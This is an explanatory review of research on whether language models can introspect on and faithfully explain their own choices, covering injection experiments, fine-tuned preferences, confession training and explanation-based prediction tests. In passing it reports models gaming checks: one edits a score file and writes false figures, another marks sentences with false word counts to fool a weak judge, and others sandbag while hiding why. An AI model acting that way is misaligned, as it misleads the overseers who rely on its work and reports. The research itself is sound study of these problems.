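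The models' activations contained the information needed to answer the questions, but models not trained to report alterations did not use it in their answers. In the two models for which Ferrara had calibrated the strength of the alterations, a simple statistical classifier applied to the activations identified altered runs with 95.8 per cent accuracy in one and 75 per cent in the other. A model specially trained to report such alterations got all 200 test trials right.

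One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, always gave the same answer about whether anything had changed, but was noticeably less confident when something had. Lederman and Mahowald found something similar in the much larger models they tested. When these models answered "no" after a thought had been injected, their middle layers often favoured "yes" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than in control trials, but later layers suppressed that answer.

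Ferrara's result doesn't refute the earlier ones, because his models were smaller and he altered individual components of the network as well as adding patterns to its activations. But it does mean that nobody should assume other models can report on their own computation because Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes could.

### What counts as introspection?

Researchers disagree about whether even the successful reports are introspection. The definition Lindsey quotes, from Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan, requires that an introspective report accurately describe an internal state and that a causal process link the two. This is close to requiring that the report be faithful and grounded.

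Siyuan Song and colleagues, including Lederman and Mahowald, consider this too weak. Suppose a model writes a rambling story, reads it back, and correctly concludes that its randomness setting is high. The setting caused the report, by way of the rambling, but anyone who read the story could have reached the same conclusion. Song and colleagues therefore require privileged access, which means that the model's process must be more reliable than any that an outsider without special knowledge could use with the same amount of computation or less.

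Lindsey prefers their definition, and also requires the model to represent the fact that it has a thought before it reports the thought. Otherwise, a network stimulated to say "love" may complete the sentence "I am thinking about" with that word without having recognised anything about itself. He admits that he has only indirect evidence of such a representation.

Claude's successful detections meet Comsa and Shanahan's standard, since the injection caused the accurate reports. They also meet Song and colleagues' standard if the outsider sees only the text, which doesn't show whether there was an injection. The same is true of Qwen-32B's correct choices from nine concepts.

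Lederman and Mahowald's results are harder to classify. The report "I detect something" passes both tests at the layers where a real effect remains after the controls. Correctly naming the concept passes the causal test, but fails Lindsey's additional requirement if the injection merely pushed the model towards the word. The eight untrained models in Ferrara's study pass neither test, and neither does Haiku's claim to have carried the 1.

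The case of the disowned word separates the two standards most clearly. The model's answer depended causally on its earlier activations. But an outsider who saw "bread" after an unrelated sentence would also have called it an accident, and after the injection she would have been right, while the model's inside information led it to the wrong answer.

The usefulness of a model's reports also depends heavily on what an outsider can examine. Ferrara's classifier read activations and easily outperformed the models' own reports, although he had to train it on labelled examples. A model that detects injections one time in five might be the best source for a user who sees only the conversation, but a developer who can read its activations may have little reason to ask it.

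### What a model can put into words

Injection experiments test whether a model reports one planted concept. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) asked more generally which of its internal representations a model can report, working mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Their method estimates how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the words the model outputs, immediately or later. They averaged this effect over a thousand prompts to find patterns that make the model more likely to output a word in general, not just in one conversation. Apart from some rescaling, the score for every word in the vocabulary is W × J × h, where h is the activations at the layer, J is their average effect on the final layer, and W is the fixed weights that turn the final layer into word scores. The highest-scoring words indicate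 what the model is poised to write about. The researchers call the part of the activations made up of a few such word patterns the "J-space".

When the researchers asked the model to think of a sport, the pattern for "soccer" scored highly just before the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced that pattern with the one for "rugby", the answer changed to "Rugby". This is not very surprising, because the researchers had selected the patterns for their effect on the model's words.

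In a harder test, the researchers used vectors obtained without the method, by asking the model to tell them about a concept, as in the injection experiments. They split each vector into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The J-space part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance, but swapping it for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the rest did so in 5 per cent of trials, and this fell to zero when they also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space.

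If other models are similar, most of what researchers inject in a concept experiment is in a form the model cannot report. This may be one reason models name the concept so rarely.

The model also uses the reportable part in some of its reasoning. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model represented "spider" without writing it. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar replacements produced the expected new answer in 70 per cent of 50 similar questions. In these cases, if the model reported its intermediate step, it would be reporting something that influenced its answer.

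But a good deal of processing bypasses the J-space. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name the language, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so the swap had made its report false without changing the information that governed its writing.

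In another test, the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width. It broke the lines in about the right place, although no number for the width appeared in the J-space. When asked how long a line was, it represented the number there and answered 46. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed this answer to 65 but did not change where the model broke the lines.

So whether a model can report something depends partly on the question, because information that guides its behaviour without being mentioned may become reportable when someone asks for it. But a correct answer does not show that the model has observed what guided its behaviour. For example, it may give the right line length and still be unable to explain how it decided where to break the line.

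The same could happen with a hiring decision. If a model had learned to mark down applicants from certain addresses as automatically as it breaks lines, the address might influence its verdict without entering the part of the activations from which the model reports. Asked for its reason, the model could cite the applicant's experience and omit the address only because it was unable to report it. Nobody has shown that hiring models work this way, but the line-breaking experiment shows that a model's report can fail to match its behaviour in this way.

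According to Anthropic's summary of the research, the J-space plays no part in most of what a language model does, such as using correct grammar or recalling simple facts. But the boundary is uncertain. The method finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it may miss some that the model could report in a phrase. Gurnee and colleagues also can't make sense of some of the method's word lists or predict which tasks will use the J-space.

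Models also leave out things they could put into words. In a test before its release, Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file containing the score. As it wrote the false figures, the method picked out the word "manipulation", although nothing in the surrounding text openly suggested deception. Inspectors could use such readings to catch a model that does not disclose what it is doing. Gurnee and colleagues warn that inspectors could not rely on these readings alone, because misconduct that training had made automatic might never appear in the J-space.

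## Models trained on choices and asked to report their preferences

To test whether a model can report its reasons for choosing, researchers have to plant something that the model bases its choices on. An injected concept such as "bread" doesn't work, because the model has never based a decision on it and it disappears when the injection stops. Researchers instead use fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on selected examples so that its weights change. If they fine-tune the model to follow a preference they made up, they know the correct answer to "why did you choose that?" before they ask.

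### Gregor Samsa's washing machine

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) made up preferences for 100 characters and taught these preferences to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Each character made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. A character's options always differed on the same five attributes, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100. The 50 training examples for each character showed two options and which one the character preferred, but did not include the weights.

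Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, later adopted this design. One of their characters is Gregor Samsa, the man who turns into an insect in Kafka's story, and he is choosing a washing machine. He prefers whichever machine has the higher score on this formula:

U(x) = Σ pᵢ × (xᵢ − minᵢ) ÷ (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the machine's value on attribute i, minᵢ and maxᵢ are the lowest and highest values that attribute can take, and pᵢ is Gregor's weight for it. The division puts every attribute on a scale from 0 to 1, so decibels and euros can go into the same sum. In an invented case with only two attributes, machines make between 40 and 80 decibels of noise and cost between €300 and €900, and Gregor's weights are +100 for noise and −40 for price.

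| | Noise | Price | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 74 dB | €750 | 100 × 0.85 − 40 × 0.75 = 55 |
| Machine B | 50 dB | €420 | 100 × 0.25 − 40 × 0.20 = 17 |

Gregor chooses machine A, which is louder and more expensive. Nobody could tell from this choice alone whether he likes noise or spending money. If he also prefers a loud, cheap machine to a quiet, expensive one, noise is the better guess. After a few dozen such choices, an observer can estimate the weight he gives to each feature.

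After training, Plunkett and colleagues had each model make 50 new choices for every character and used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to find the weights that best predicted those choices. In separate conversations, they showed the model two options and asked it to state, from −100 to 100, how heavily it was weighting each attribute, without saying which option it preferred. They then calculated the correlation between the reported weights and those estimated from the choices. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

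| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Intended weights and weights behind the choices | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights behind the choices and reported weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Weights behind the choices and the original model's reports | 0.10 | −0.01 |

The random weights matter because they make a report easier to distinguish from a plausible guess. Anybody would guess that Gregor wants a quiet, cheap machine, but the random weights were just as likely to make him want a loud, expensive one. Common sense could help only if training had left some of the model's ordinary tastes in place, making a guess based on them partly right. The last row of the table shows that this could be at most a minor factor, because the original models had those tastes and their reports were almost useless. The fine-tuned models also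 could not have inferred their weights from earlier choices, as the recruiter's assistant did, because the conversation contained none.

To improve the reports, Plunkett and colleagues showed the models the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The models also became better at reporting preferences they had not been trained to have, such as which cereal they thought Jean Valjean would prefer. For 100 new characters with such preferences, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini. This result is less secure than the others because a model may well report an ordinary preference correctly by making a sensible guess.

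The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of in a study of people is about 0.80. They conclude that the trained models report their weights about as accurately as humans do. This gives some support to the equal-opacity argument's claim that machines can give reasons as good as ours. But it compares models trained specifically on this task with people who did a different one.

### Right for the wrong reason

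The reports in this experiment are moderately faithful, but it is harder to say whether they are grounded. The fine-tuning examples might teach a model to choose loud machines for Gregor and separately teach it to say that Gregor likes noise. The statement would then be true, but the preference would not have caused it. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, call this "causal bypassing". They compare it to someone who reads in a book on cognitive biases that people generally use a certain mental shortcut, and on that basis correctly says that he is using it.

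Plunkett and colleagues leave open which of these happened in their models. The difference matters in practice because a model that has merely stored the fact "I like noise" will keep reporting it after its preference changes, or in situations where the preference works differently.

More questioning would not settle the matter. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) makes the same point about explanations that omit a factor known to have changed the answer. The network may have ignored that factor when composing the explanation, or used it without naming it. The transcript looks the same either way, so telling the two apart requires examining the computation.

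### Accurate choices first, accurate reports later

Atkinson and colleagues could do that because they used models with published weights. They wanted two models that chose equally well but differed in how well they reported their preferences.

Atkinson and colleagues trained models from the Qwen3 family, with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, on the choices of 100 characters. They left the original weights unchanged and trained an "adapter", a small set of additional weights attached to each layer. Models of every size learned to choose well. Before this training, all but the smallest had reported their preferences better than chance, presumably because common sense guided both their choices and their reports. Training on random preferences destroyed that agreement, and only the 32-billion-parameter model began to recover it. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up with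 negative scores, which means they tended to report the opposite of what they did. The researchers cannot fully explain this.

They then adjusted the training of the largest model and saved copies, called checkpoints, along the way. Between checkpoints 1000 and 3000, the correlation between its choices and the intended preferences rose from 0.82 to 0.92. Over the same period, the correlation between its choices and its reports rose from 0.25 to 0.83, even though no training example included a request for a report.

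The two checkpoints seem to differ in where the network kept the preferences. When the researchers removed the adapter layer by layer, the later checkpoint lost its preferences five or six layers closer to the input than the earlier one. If noise starts to affect the computation only near the output, it may be early enough to change the choice between A and B but too late for the model to describe it.

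Comparing two checkpoints cannot establish this, since many other things change during training, but a further experiment makes it more convincing. When the adapter could alter all 40 layers of the 14-billion-parameter model, the model chose well but could not report accurately. When Atkinson and colleagues confined the adapter to the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, the reports became much more accurate. When they confined it to later layers, the reports were unrelated to the choices or contradicted them.

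The sudden late improvement is probably not a general law. In Google's Gemma 4 models, accurate reports again appeared only at the larger size, 31 billion parameters, but there they either improved together with the choices or never became accurate. In a single run where the large Qwen model wrote a chain of thought before reporting, its reports were comparatively accurate throughout. This may be because written text re-enters the network at the first layer, which gives a preference stored near the top another chance to influence the answer.

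### A test for grounding

If a report comes from the preference that drives the choices, the network should use some of the same parts for choosing and for reporting. Atkinson and colleagues turned this idea into a test:

1. Take the early and the late checkpoint and freeze them. Pick a character that neither has seen, and train a small new adapter for that character's choices on top of each. The one built on the late checkpoint reports faithfully, and the one built on the early checkpoint does not.
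2. While the model makes choices, turn the new adapter up gradually from zero to full strength, and estimate how much each of its parts contributes to the change in the output. This gives a long list of numbers, a.
3. Do the same while the model reports its weights, which gives a second list, b.
4. Calculate the cosine similarity of the two lists, (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|). It is 1 if the same parts matter in the same proportions and 0 if there is no overlap.

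With only three parts, contributions of (3, 4, 0) to choosing and (4, 3, 0) to reporting would give a similarity of 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96. If choosing depended only on the third part, with contributions of (0, 0, 5), the similarity would be 0.

Freezing the checkpoints is a sensible precaution. Both tasks require the network to recognise the character and move information about him to the right place in the text, and they may well use the same mechanisms to do so. The frozen checkpoint already contains such mechanisms, so the new adapter should mostly hold the preferences themselves.

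Over 32 pairs of adapters, the average similarity was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones. In the faithful models, choosing and reporting both relied most on layer 38. In the unfaithful models, reporting also relied most on layer 38, but choosing relied most on layer 49, which is too late for reporting to use.

These figures are estimates of the effect of removing a part, so the researchers also tested the parts directly. They ranked the parts by importance for one task, switched on only the top few, and had the model do the other task. Faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the adapter's effect. This is good evidence against causal bypassing in the faithful group, because a separately stored statement would not depend so much on the parts that make the choices.

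Nobody needs to read the reports for the test to work, so they could be in an unknown language. But the test cannot yet reliably show whether any particular model is faithful. The scores of the faithful models vary widely, with a standard deviation of 0.26. If they follow a bell curve, about one faithful model in six would score below the average unfaithful one. Atkinson and colleagues accept a high similarity as evidence of faithfulness but say that a low one is not strong evidence against it. A faithful model with a low score might even be what they call a "correct confabulator", which reports accurately by some other means, as the recruiter's assistant did.

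Another weakness is that every faithful model in the comparison was based on the late checkpoint and every unfaithful one on the early checkpoint, so the similarity might reflect something else about the late checkpoint. To check this within a single checkpoint, Atkinson and colleagues tested whether the characters that the early checkpoint reports on more accurately also show more overlap. Across 100 characters, they found a correlation of 0.197, with a margin of error that only just excludes zero. They call this "a sign of life", which seems fair. The preferences were also much simpler than a recruiter's reasons usually are, since each came from a formula that adds up five attributes.

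### Learning from out-of-date explanations

In those experiments, accurate reports appeared as a by-product. Developers who want to train a model directly to give accurate reports can record how it behaves, write explanations that are true of that behaviour and train the model to produce them. The problem is that this training also changes the model's behaviour, so the model would probably learn to describe accurately how it behaved before the training.

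Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that this need not happen. Their explanations are answers to a counterfactual question. In their first task, the model answers a multiple-choice question that includes a hint, such as "Hint: A". The researchers then ask how its answer would change if the hint were removed. Suppose the original model, M₀, answers A with the hint and B without it. The explanation it learns to give is then that the answer would change to B. Training makes this quantity as small as possible for the model M:

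L(M) = E[−log p_M(e | q)] + λ × E[KL(p_M₀(y | x) ‖ p_M(y | x))]

In the first term, q is the question about the hint and e is the explanation that was true of M₀. This term is small when M gives e a high probability. The second term concerns ordinary answers y to ordinary inputs x. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and it is zero if M still answers exactly as M₀ did. E is the average over the training examples. λ sets how strongly the training holds the model to its old behaviour, and it was 1 in the main experiments.

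The model's behaviour still drifts somewhat. For example, the trained model may now answer B with or without the hint. The explanation it learned is then false, and the correct one is that the hint makes no difference to its answer. Among cases where the old and new explanations differed, Guo and colleagues counted how often the model gave the one that matched its current behaviour.

| Task for Qwen3-8B | What the question imagines removing | Explanation fitted current behaviour |
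|---|---|---|
| Answering exam questions | A hint | 79% |
| Judging who is at fault in a story from Reddit | An instruction that frames the story as someone else's post | 82% |
| Refusing or granting a request | A description of the user's role | 63% |

The new behaviour might have been easier to describe. To check, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model to explain the trained model's answers to the exam questions. The copy was right 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for the trained model explaining itself. The copy was about as well placed as any outsider could be, since it started from the same weights and had studied the other model's behaviour, so the trained model's higher score is some evidence of privileged access. Without such training, Qwen3-8B explained itself correctly in only 14 to 18 per cent of cases.

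They also looked for a shared mechanism, using a different method from Atkinson and colleagues. They copied activations from one prompt into another, at one layer and token at a time, and measured how much each change shifted the model's answer and its explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89, so the places in the network that mattered for the answer were largely those that mattered for the explanation. In the untrained model, the correlation was 0.20. But when the researchers looked at how the model answers without the hint, copying activations moved the answer and explanation together in only one of the two directions they tried.

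The effect disappeared when λ was zero and nothing held the model to its old behaviour. The model then drifted much further from that behaviour, and its explanations fitted the original model better than the trained one. The transplant correlation fell to 0.527. A very small λ, about 0.005, was enough to restore the effect.

Guo and colleagues suspect that the explanations have to stay mostly true of the model while it is learning from them. When they rewrote the explanations at every step so that a fixed share matched the model's current behaviour, the effect appeared at 70 per cent and above, but at 60 per cent the explanations broke down. This makes sense if the easiest way for a model to fit many mostly true statements about itself is to predict its own behaviour, with the false statements acting as noise. It would also account for their finding that a Llama model's explanations could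 be used to train Qwen, although Qwen's accuracy about itself dropped from 88 to 69 per cent. But training in larger steps made the model drift far from the explanations and strengthened the effect. Guo and colleagues report this as evidence against their hypothesis, so the exact condition for the effect remains unknown.

The ability extended to behaviour the model acquired later. While the model learned to explain its answers to real science questions, the researchers also taught it answers to nonsense ones, without explanations. It correctly explained how a hint had affected 90.5 per cent of the nonsense answers it had learned, and 79.8 per cent of its answers to new nonsense questions.

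These experiments cover a narrow kind of explanation. Each model learned to answer one type of question in a fixed format, and the researchers always named the factor they were asking about. An employer could presumably train a hiring model to report whether its decision would change if the applicant's age were removed. This would be useful, but someone would first have to suspect that age was affecting the decisions.

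### Rewarding a model for confessing

Researchers at OpenAI have tried to get models to report what they did wrong. They described the method, called confessions, in a December 2025 paper, and *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported further results the next month. After answering, the model is asked to write a second text that lists what a good answer should have done, states whether its answer did it, and mentions any doubts. Another model judges this text and rewards it only for honesty. The confession does not affect the first answer's reward, so a model that cheated is not penalized for admitting it.

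A model that learned to fool the judge of its answers could presumably learn to fool the judge of its confessions too. Barak and colleagues reply with an example in which an honest attempt at a programming task has a 10 per cent chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50 per cent chance, so training will favour the trick. A false denial in the confession might also succeed half the time. But a model that cheated can point to the trick, which is easy to verify, so an honest confession should succeed more than half the time, and training will favour honesty in the confession.

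In the main demonstration, users asked for texts whose sentences had a set number of words, and the judge was a weak model that counted badly. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that did not have twelve words. As training went on, the judge became worse at detecting answers that broke the rule, while the accuracy of the confessions, which the same judge assessed, rose to nearly 100 per cent.

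The January results are more mixed. Across several tests of misbehaviour that differed from the training tasks, training made the model more likely to admit that it had broken a specific requirement. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference. The model did worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly, in which the instructions said that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50 per cent. In most of the apparent failures, it confessed to submitting wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay below the threshold. Barak and colleagues treat these as borderline cases, but they are failures for anyone who wants to know the model's reasons, because it left out its motive.

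Confessions also did poorly at revealing the influence of a hint or a bias. In many of those tests, a monitor that read the confession did worse than one that read the chain of thought. That fits the word-count example, in which an honest confession requires no self-observation because anyone can count the words and see that the answer broke the rule.

Barak and colleagues think the model may have an advantage over an outside monitor because it can draw on the activations from its original answer. A good test, which they propose but had not yet run, is whether the model's confessions are more accurate about its own answers than about another model's answers.

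A model can also admit to things it does not do. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B falsely admitted to four traits, including inventing citations and promoting itself, on 17.5 to 20 per cent of the relevant questions, although nobody had trained it to have them. Two newer Qwen models did so on 0 to 2.5 per cent. These percentages are rough because there were 40 questions for each trait. None of the three models had been through OpenAI's training. Still, an auditor who counted admissions without checking them would have thought Llama much worse than it was.

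### Does the behaviour ever follow the reason?

Peters argued that a machine's explanations, unlike a person's, do not feed back into its decisions. The experiments with Gregor Samsa and with hints have connected explanations to behaviour much more closely than he expected, but the explanations change to match the behaviour, and he is concerned with the reverse. If a hiring model trained in this way began to reject older applicants, it might accurately report that age now made a difference, but it would go on rejecting them. Barak and colleagues say much the same of confessions, which report misconduct without preventing it.

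One design deliberately prevents the reporter from affecting the model's main work. In *Split Personality Training* (2026), the honest reporter is an adapter that the software switches off while the model does that work. This is sound engineering, because training the reporter then cannot damage the model's other abilities. But the design also recreates the separation between decider and explainer that Peters complained about.

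Guo and colleagues observed that training a model on explanations can change its behaviour. When they trained the model without the term that held it to its old answers, its answers changed considerably. But the answers became less consistent with the explanations, while keeping one's word would require the opposite change.

Two other findings come closer to showing that models apply their stated reasons to later choices. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) reports that a model's earlier answers in a conversation influence its later answers to different questions, even though nothing asks it to be consistent. This finding concerns answers rather than reasons. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared models' choices between risky options when they were and were not asked to explain them. Asking for an explanation shifted the choices of conversational models but hardly changed those of more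 than half of the reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1. This indicates that having to explain a choice can affect that choice, but it does not show that the model applies the stated reason to the next one.

The most direct approach is for developers to train a model to behave consistently with its own descriptions of its behaviour, as Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) propose in *Position*. *Self-CTRL* (2026) does this by generating explanations and behaviour separately and rewarding the model when they agree. Part of the method trains the behaviour to match the explanations, so the model's reasons do influence its actions, but only during training. When the model later gives a new reason to a new applicant, its behaviour has not been trained to match that reason.

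A study of regulative reasons would have to show that a model decides a later case differently because of the reason it gave for an earlier one. Finding that the two agree is not enough. A model that already cares a great deal about experience will cite experience when it rejects one applicant and will reject the next inexperienced applicant as well, even if its explanation had no effect on anything. The researcher therefore has to vary the reason and keep everything else the same:

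1. Show the model an applicant who has little experience and also a long gap in employment, and let it reject him.
2. Write the explanation into the model's reply. In half the conversations, chosen at random, it cites experience, and in the other half it cites the gap. Both are true of the applicant.
3. Present a second applicant, who has little experience but no gap, and record how often the model rejects her.
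4. Repeat the experiment with the same two sentences as remarks by a human colleague instead of the model.

Suppose the model rejects the second applicant in 70 of 100 conversations after the stated reason "too little experience" and in 50 of 100 after "a long gap in employment", a difference of 20 percentage points. If the colleague's remark makes the same difference, the model is responding to whatever the text emphasises, regardless of whose reason it was. The result would resemble what Peters describes in people only if the model's own words had an additional effect. Models sometimes disown words that someone else has put into their replies, so the researcher should also check that the model accepts the explanation as its own.

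A harder version would make the second applicant so charming that the model would normally invite her. A model that merely repeats its earlier words would probably invite her despite them.

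## A moral dilemma with the victims swapped: does the stated principle hold?

A self-driving car's brakes have failed. If it continues straight, it will crash into a concrete barrier and kill the four men inside. If it swerves, it will kill four women who are crossing on a red light. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave this dilemma to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, and both models let the car continue. GPT-5.2 explained that staying on course is generally preferable to swerving, and that a car should not hit pedestrians if it can hit a barrier instead. Claude Opus 4.5 cited a "principle of not taking active measures to cause direct harm to others".

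The researchers then put the women in the car and the men on the crossing. Both models now chose to swerve and kill the men, although all the reasons they had given for choosing the barrier still applied.

The models seem to have preferred to spare the women, though each model answered each version only once and the researchers picked this example from thousands. On another evenly balanced dilemma, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was choosing "arbitrarily only to fulfill the requirement to choose". A model that chose at random in both versions would have a one in four chance of killing the men both times, but its stated principle still would not have determined either choice.

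Unlike with Gregor Samsa's taste for noise, researchers had not planted a preference in these models, so nobody knew the true reason in advance. A second case can still show that the stated reason is wrong or incomplete.

### Measuring what an explanation predicts

Mayne and colleagues wanted a test that also gives explanations credit for what they get right. They argue that experiments with misleading hints will stop working as models learn to resist hints, though that had not yet happened to the models Young tested in early 2026. Their own test works as follows:

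1. Give the model a case, such as an employee's record, and ask whether she is likely to leave the company. The model answers and explains its answer.
2. Find another record in the same dataset that differs in one or two features.
3. Ask a second language model, the predictor, how the first will answer on the new record. The predictor sees the first record and the answer to it. It makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it.
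4. Give the new record to the first model and check both predictions.

If A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without explanations and A₁ its accuracy with them, the normalized simulatability gain is

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) ÷ (1 − A₀)

Suppose explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent. It now gets 21 cases in 100 wrong instead of 30, so the gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 0.30, meaning that explanations removed 30 per cent of the errors. A gain of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain means explanations made the predictions worse.

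The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Six datasets contained records of patients, employees, bank customers and people in a census, and the seventh contained crash dilemmas. Every model's explanations improved the average accuracy of the five predictors. The gains ranged from 11 per cent for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5 per cent for a fairly small Gemma model. Accuracy for GPT-5.2 rose from 72.5 to 82 per cent, a gain of 35 per cent.

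These gains depend partly on the predictor. Without an explanation, the predictors often expected the answer to change when it did not, and any text that made the first answer look settled might have corrected some of those errors. The two most accurate predictors also gained less by this measure, just under a quarter, compared with about a third for the other three.

Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer, to test whether any plausible text would work as well.

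| Model family | Gain from the model's own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |

The models' own explanations were better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, but a model that had seen only the case and the answer could provide around nine-tenths of the benefit. Most of what makes a self-explanation useful could therefore also come from a well-informed outsider.

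One example shows where the rest comes from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a new employee on a low salary would leave. GPT-5.2 gave her short time at the company as the main reason, while Sonnet cited a low salary and an entry-level job for someone of her age and education. In the second record, she had a higher degree and three to five years at the company. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, and Sonnet that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted both models' second answers when they saw each model's own explanation, and got both wrong when the explanations were swapped.

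Mayne and colleagues take this advantage as evidence that models have privileged access to their own decisions, and note that it also appears in the Gemma models, which write no chain of thought to draw on. But a model whose training has made it sensitive to length of service will probably also mention length of service when it explains an answer, because the same network produces the answer and the explanation. Its explanation could therefore be a new judgement about the employee that resembles the first, rather than a report of how it reached the first. The outsider had also seen only one answer. Someone who had studied hundreds of the model's answers, as the recruiter's assistant had, might have matched the model's own account.

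### Explanations that mislead every reader

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors guess wrong after reading it. The share of explanations that were highly misleading ranged from 5.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1 per cent for the smallest Qwen model, with GPT-5.2 at 7.7 per cent. Some predictors would have guessed wrong anyway, so these figures somewhat overstate how often the explanations misled predictors.

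In one such case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000 in 1994. It gave her job as an executive as the main reason and mentioned neither her race nor her marital status. When the record described a black, divorced woman with the same job, it predicted that she earned less than that. Race and marital status had both changed, so the pair does not show which of them changed the prediction, or whether the difference was due to chance.

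Cases like this were not typical of the census records. Explanations were no more likely to be highly misleading when race, sex or age changed than when they stayed the same. They were more likely to be so when education or occupation changed, which Mayne and colleagues think suggests that the models mostly struggle to describe how they use relevant facts and are not hiding a bias.

Explanations improved predictions much less for the crash dilemmas, with an average gain of 6 per cent, compared with 42.8 per cent for diabetes diagnoses. For all four Gemma models and the two smallest Qwen models, explanations of moral choices made predictions worse, with a gain of −30 per cent for Gemma 3 12B. The datasets differ in many ways, so the subject may not be the cause, but it would not be surprising if moral explanations were less informative. A principle against swerving sounds respectable even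 if something else decided the case, whereas few people would defend a diabetes diagnosis with an irrelevant fact.

A model also gets no credit on this test for admitting that it chose arbitrarily. If GPT-5.2 really had no reason to prefer one group, its admission was the best explanation available, but nobody could have used it to predict the next answer. To check such a claim, a researcher would have to repeat the question many times and see whether the answers split evenly.

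### Human readers became surer but hardly more accurate

All of these predictors were language models, and people may not benefit as much. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), Hong and Roth had 28 people predict how GPT-4, a much older model, would answer yes-or-no questions. Participants saw its answer to a related question, made a guess, and guessed again after reading its explanation.

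Their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, a gain of about 5 per cent by the measure above. That is about 15 more correct guesses out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5. Seeing a question for the second time may have made them more confident with little reason.

According to participants' notes, an explanation helped when it stated a criterion that applied directly to the new question. They had to guess when the new question changed a condition that the explanation had not mentioned. Sometimes a persuasive detail led them away from a correct first guess. One participant read that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and concluded that it would classify police work as dangerous, but the comparison did not determine GPT-4's next answer.

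The two studies used different questions and different models, so the gap between a 5 per cent gain and a 35 per cent gain is not due only to whether the readers were humans or machines. But when Hong and Roth had a language model make the same predictions as people, it agreed with their guesses only about 60 per cent of the time. So developers who use automated predictors to measure explanations should not assume that customers learn as much from those explanations as the predictors do.

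### Telling a model that it chose the other answer

People in the choice-blindness experiments defended choices they had not made. Wu tried the experiment on 15 language models. Each model read two possible replies to a user, picked the better one and explained why. The experimenter then wrote "Great, so you preferred Response A" to a model that had picked B, and asked what made A stronger.

Nine of the 15 models went along with this in at most 1.5 per cent of trials, and the other six in 4.1 to 33 per cent. That is much better than Wu's human annotators did, but the models could check the claim against their own choice and explanation, which were still in the conversation. The annotators saw only the substituted answer.

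Wu therefore repeated the test with models that had given only the letter of their choice, without reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim in 51.7 per cent of trials, up from 1.5 per cent with its reasoning, even though it could still read the letter it had chosen. Three other models also accepted the claim significantly more often. Six remained nearly perfect with or without their reasoning, and one did better without it. So some models' apparent knowledge of their own preference depended on being able to reread their reasoning.

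Open pressure had a far stronger effect. In another version, the experimenter described the model's choice correctly but added "I think Response A is much better" and asked it to reconsider, without giving any argument for that response. Thirteen models took this test in its correct form, and the median model changed its answer in 91.4 per cent of trials. Most of the models had just shown that they could tell which answer they had chosen.

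Changing one's mind here can be reasonable, since both replies could be mediocre and another person's opinion is some evidence about which is better. But if a model will explain why B is better and then, on request, why A is, neither explanation does much to help the user predict what it will choose later.

### A rating that follows the label on a button

A milder influence can have a similar effect on self-reports. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, had four models try to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt for a new reason. With each action, a model also had to rate its strain from 1 ("at ease") to 7 ("maximum distress"). One of its tools did nothing, but was described as relieving strain and resetting the model's processing to a neutral state.

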